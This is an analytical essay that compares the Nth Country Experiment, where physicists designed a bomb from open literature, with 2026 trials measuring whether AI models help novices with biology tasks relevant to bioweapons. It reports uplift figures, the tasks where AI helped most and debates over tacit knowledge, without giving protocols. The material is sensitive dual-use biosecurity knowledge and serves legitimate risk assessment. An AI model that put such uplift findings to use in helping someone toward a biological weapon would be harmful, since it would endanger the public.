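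The value of the delay depends on what else the bomb-maker lacks. A state that needs years to produce plutonium can design its weapon in the meantime, so a published design would save it some effort but might not get it a first bomb any sooner. For a group that had stolen fissile material, the design could be one of the main things still missing, and each month of delay would give the authorities more time to find the group. A government can guard fissile material and keep bomb designs secret at the same time. The case for secrecy is strong for the finished design, weaker for an old reading list, and very hard to make for facts that the Energy Department has already released in another report.

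### If the material were not scarce

Writers on information hazards seem to have made little use of the experiment, although it is a rare direct test of how well secrecy protects a dangerous design. In considering whether the United States could classify AI research, Mark and Scher take their precedents from the Atomic Energy Act and the *Progressive* case, and Bostrom's best-known argument on information hazards uses an imaginary weapon.

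In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers an easy way to set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. With no rare material to guard, governments would have to try to confiscate some of the most common objects in the world. Secrecy would fail too. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea further. If the government banned nuclear physics, the students it shut out would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would also discover the secret independently.

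The Livermore result makes that last part of the story more believable, because it shows that people could rediscover a closely held design once they knew one existed. But the spread of design knowledge has been tolerable partly because fissile material is so hard to make. A dangerous technology with cheap ingredients would lack that protection, and guarding the materials would help little.

Bostrom also describes "moderately easy nukes", a case closer to the experiment, in which five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite be enough to threaten civilisation, since most cities would probably survive. The experiment's participants put in a similar amount of work, but they were highly trained and produced only a paper design, so the real world of the 1960s was a good deal safer than this scenario. Bostrom is more pessimistic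 about a case where the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release. One successful group would then be enough to threaten civilisation, and he thinks it would probably not last more than a few years without far stronger policing or global governance.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, distrusts policy based on such extreme cases. He has not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. Bostrom does not claim that the world is already vulnerable in this way, so the objection applies more to people who cite his scenario as a description of current trends. It does not affect Bostrom's narrower point about nuclear weapons, that nobody chose to make fissile material scarce.

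## Comparison with tests of AI assistance in biology

Researchers who test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons use a method much like Livermore's. They give novices a task that normally requires specialists and see how far they get. The link is mostly an analogy drawn by readers, because the two 2026 studies that provide most of the evidence do not cite the Nth Country Experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on novices working in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on novices solving biology problems on a computer.

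Both studies measure uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what they can do with other available resources. Measuring it takes two groups, one with AI and one without. The Livermore experiment had no comparison group because it tested whether the open literature was enough to design a weapon. In a modern study, its three physicists would belong to the group without AI. Since they succeeded, an AI model could have made them faster but could not have raised their success rate. They don't match the group without AI exactly, because Livermore's staff ran calculations for them on request, and people now use AI models for similar help.

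### A trial in a physical laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

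The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Few participants succeeded in either group. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible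 with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The organisers had chosen the size of the trial by assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters also expected too much, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

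The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without. The P value for that gap was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, even with a one-sided test, which makes the threshold easier to meet. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with AI and 40 of 64 without. However, the trial tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke, which weakens this evidence.

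People with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but its range includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect.

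As the weeks passed, participants who had AI lowered their opinion of how much it helped, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, reporting that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They used eight sets of biology problems, including questions on laboratory troubleshooting and coding tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

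The figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, since the paper gives an odds-ratio confidence interval for it, from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, an increase of about 3.4 times, though most of their answers were still wrong. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, without AI and 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205, with it. The ratio of the two is 3.9, and rounding in the published percentages can explain the difference from 4.16.

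The study also had few participants. Only ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47 with technical training did the long coding tasks, typically one each. Because the ten answered many questions, the result is better evidence about the range of questions than about the range of people.

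Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices because they had more time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test, for example. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent.

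The exception to the general pattern was a long virology problem, on which the group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with it 53 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The organisers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage because participants had to read the literature rather than find it. If so, AI helps novices partly by showing them which public sources matter, as Livermore's deleted bibliography would for a bomb designer. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the organisers accidentally left a section out of the instructions for this problem, and their analysis of participants' notes suggested that AI helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information.

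### How both results can hold

One of the two studies used on-screen questions, which need only a correct answer, while the main measure in the Active Site trial required success at three laboratory tasks, which take days or weeks to carry out. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call practical skill the missing link in earlier research, which had mostly tested whether AI helped people develop hypothetical plans. The laboratory trial makes a gain as large as 3.4 times unlikely for its core tasks, but a doubling remains possible.

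AI seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that task depends on hands-on skills such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The AI group did no better than the other group on a task that involved assembling DNA, which depended more on analysing sequences and choosing the right components. The models often got these wrong. Some of the laboratory failures therefore came from errors in the models' written advice, which better models could correct even if people's manual skills did not improve.

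Both studies used models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Earlier tests by the developers also suggest that uplift on written tasks has grown. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and inconclusive improvement. By May 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53 times in a trial on acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues say that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. The two companies used different tests, so their results can't be used to calculate how fast uplift grew.

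### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The weight to give the laboratory result depends partly on how much biology relies on tacit knowledge, a lack of which may also have limited the Livermore designers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They draw on this case and on past efforts to write down how to produce viruses to list the elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance and could already lead a motivated user to a biological weapon.

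The bomb-maker is a counterexample to the claim that such work always needs a teacher, but a single success cannot show how many others tried and failed. The dialogues tested what the models could explain but not whether a novice could carry it out. The Active Site trial tested something close to that with newer models, and 73 of the 77 people who had access to them did not complete the core tasks.

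The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, arguing that a written protocol contains only the knowledge its authors could put into words. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three of the project's five years, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

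Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that an AI model could pass on. Some of it is spread across a team, with no member holding all of it, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A novice also lacks the background to notice when a model's advice is wrong. Producing an agent is only one stage of making a weapon, and she thinks the hardest part is often fitting the stages together, especially in a covert programme, where secrecy hinders learning.

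Her evidence is strongest for large state programmes that produced weapons in bulk. It is weaker for the case that worries Brent and McKelvey, a small group trying to make a contagious agent, which would spread by itself. On laboratory skill, the most informative people in the Active Site trial may be those without AI, who are the closest biological equivalent to the Livermore team. Five of the 76 completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher, so personal contact was not essential, though nearly everyone failed without it. The popularity of YouTube suggests that the old distinction is weakening partly because a video can show a technique that a written protocol leaves out.

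### Whether novices are the right people to test

Trained scientists might gain more from AI than novices do, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already have some of the manual skills. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why their result differs so much from reports of AI speeding up professional research. The Livermore participants were also trained scientists, though new to weapons design. A closer biological equivalent would be a team of recent PhDs from another branch of biology, with years to spend on the problem.

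The objection is a good one, but trained people do not necessarily have more to gain. AI can add little except speed for people who can already do a task, and OpenAI's 2024 evaluation, which tested both biology experts and students, found no conclusive effect in either direction. Uplift may well be greatest for people in between, who have enough training to use the advice but not enough to manage without it. Novices still matter because there are far more of them, so even a low success rate could add many capable people.

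Experts are also harder to study. One commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to the Active Site trial, said it was difficult to establish how well experts perform without AI. Another replied that randomly dividing about 100 experts into groups would probably solve the problem despite their varied abilities. Recruiting them would be hard, because they would have to leave their own research for weeks.

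### Where the analogy fails

The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Nth Country Experiment | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three physicists with new doctorates | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, ten of whom answered the written questions |
| Time | About three person-years in total | Up to 39 four-hour sessions each | Up to 13 hours per task |
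| Help available | Open literature, and calculations on request | Internet, with or without AI | Internet, with or without AI |
| Task | Design a plutonium bomb on paper | Laboratory work with harmless materials | Biology problems on a computer |
| Comparison group | None | 76 people without AI | The same ten people without AI on the written questions; separate groups for coding |
| Judge of success | Livermore's own staff | Assessors who did not know who had used AI | Answer keys and scoring rubrics |

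The Livermore team put in about forty times as many hours as any one person in the laboratory trial could. Some of the biology novices might have succeeded with more time, so their failure rate is a poor guide to what a group with more time could do. The novices did have an advantage in feedback, because a person growing cells can see within days whether the cells have died and try again, while the bomb designers had to request a calculation.

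The modern trial also has better safeguards against wishful judging. Livermore judged its own project, whereas assessors in the modern trial received samples from both groups mixed together. The organisers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the work and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

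The Livermore experiment tested weapon design but not production. Someone copying a known pathogen for a biological weapon does not need to design it, so the difficulty lies in producing and weaponizing it. A biological exercise that ended with a plan on paper, as Livermore's did, would therefore leave out most of the difficult work.

The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which no adviser, human or AI, can supply, and biology has no obvious equivalent. Brent and McKelvey's test case starts from synthetic DNA that a customer can buy. Suppliers can screen orders and governments can restrict dangerous pathogens, but these controls cover things that many laboratories can make or handle. The Active Site trial, like the Livermore experiment, left out obtaining materials and setting up a facility, so it does not show how difficult those steps would be.

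*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, covers the particular problems that biological weapons programmes face compared with nuclear ones. Living agents are sensitive to handling and to their surroundings, and both the American and Soviet programmes at times had contamination that they could not overcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that export controls force a covert programme to combine equipment from different sources, which may not work together. These barriers are real, but most of them are matters of skill, experience and organisation, so better advice could reduce them, whereas it could not relieve a shortage of plutonium.
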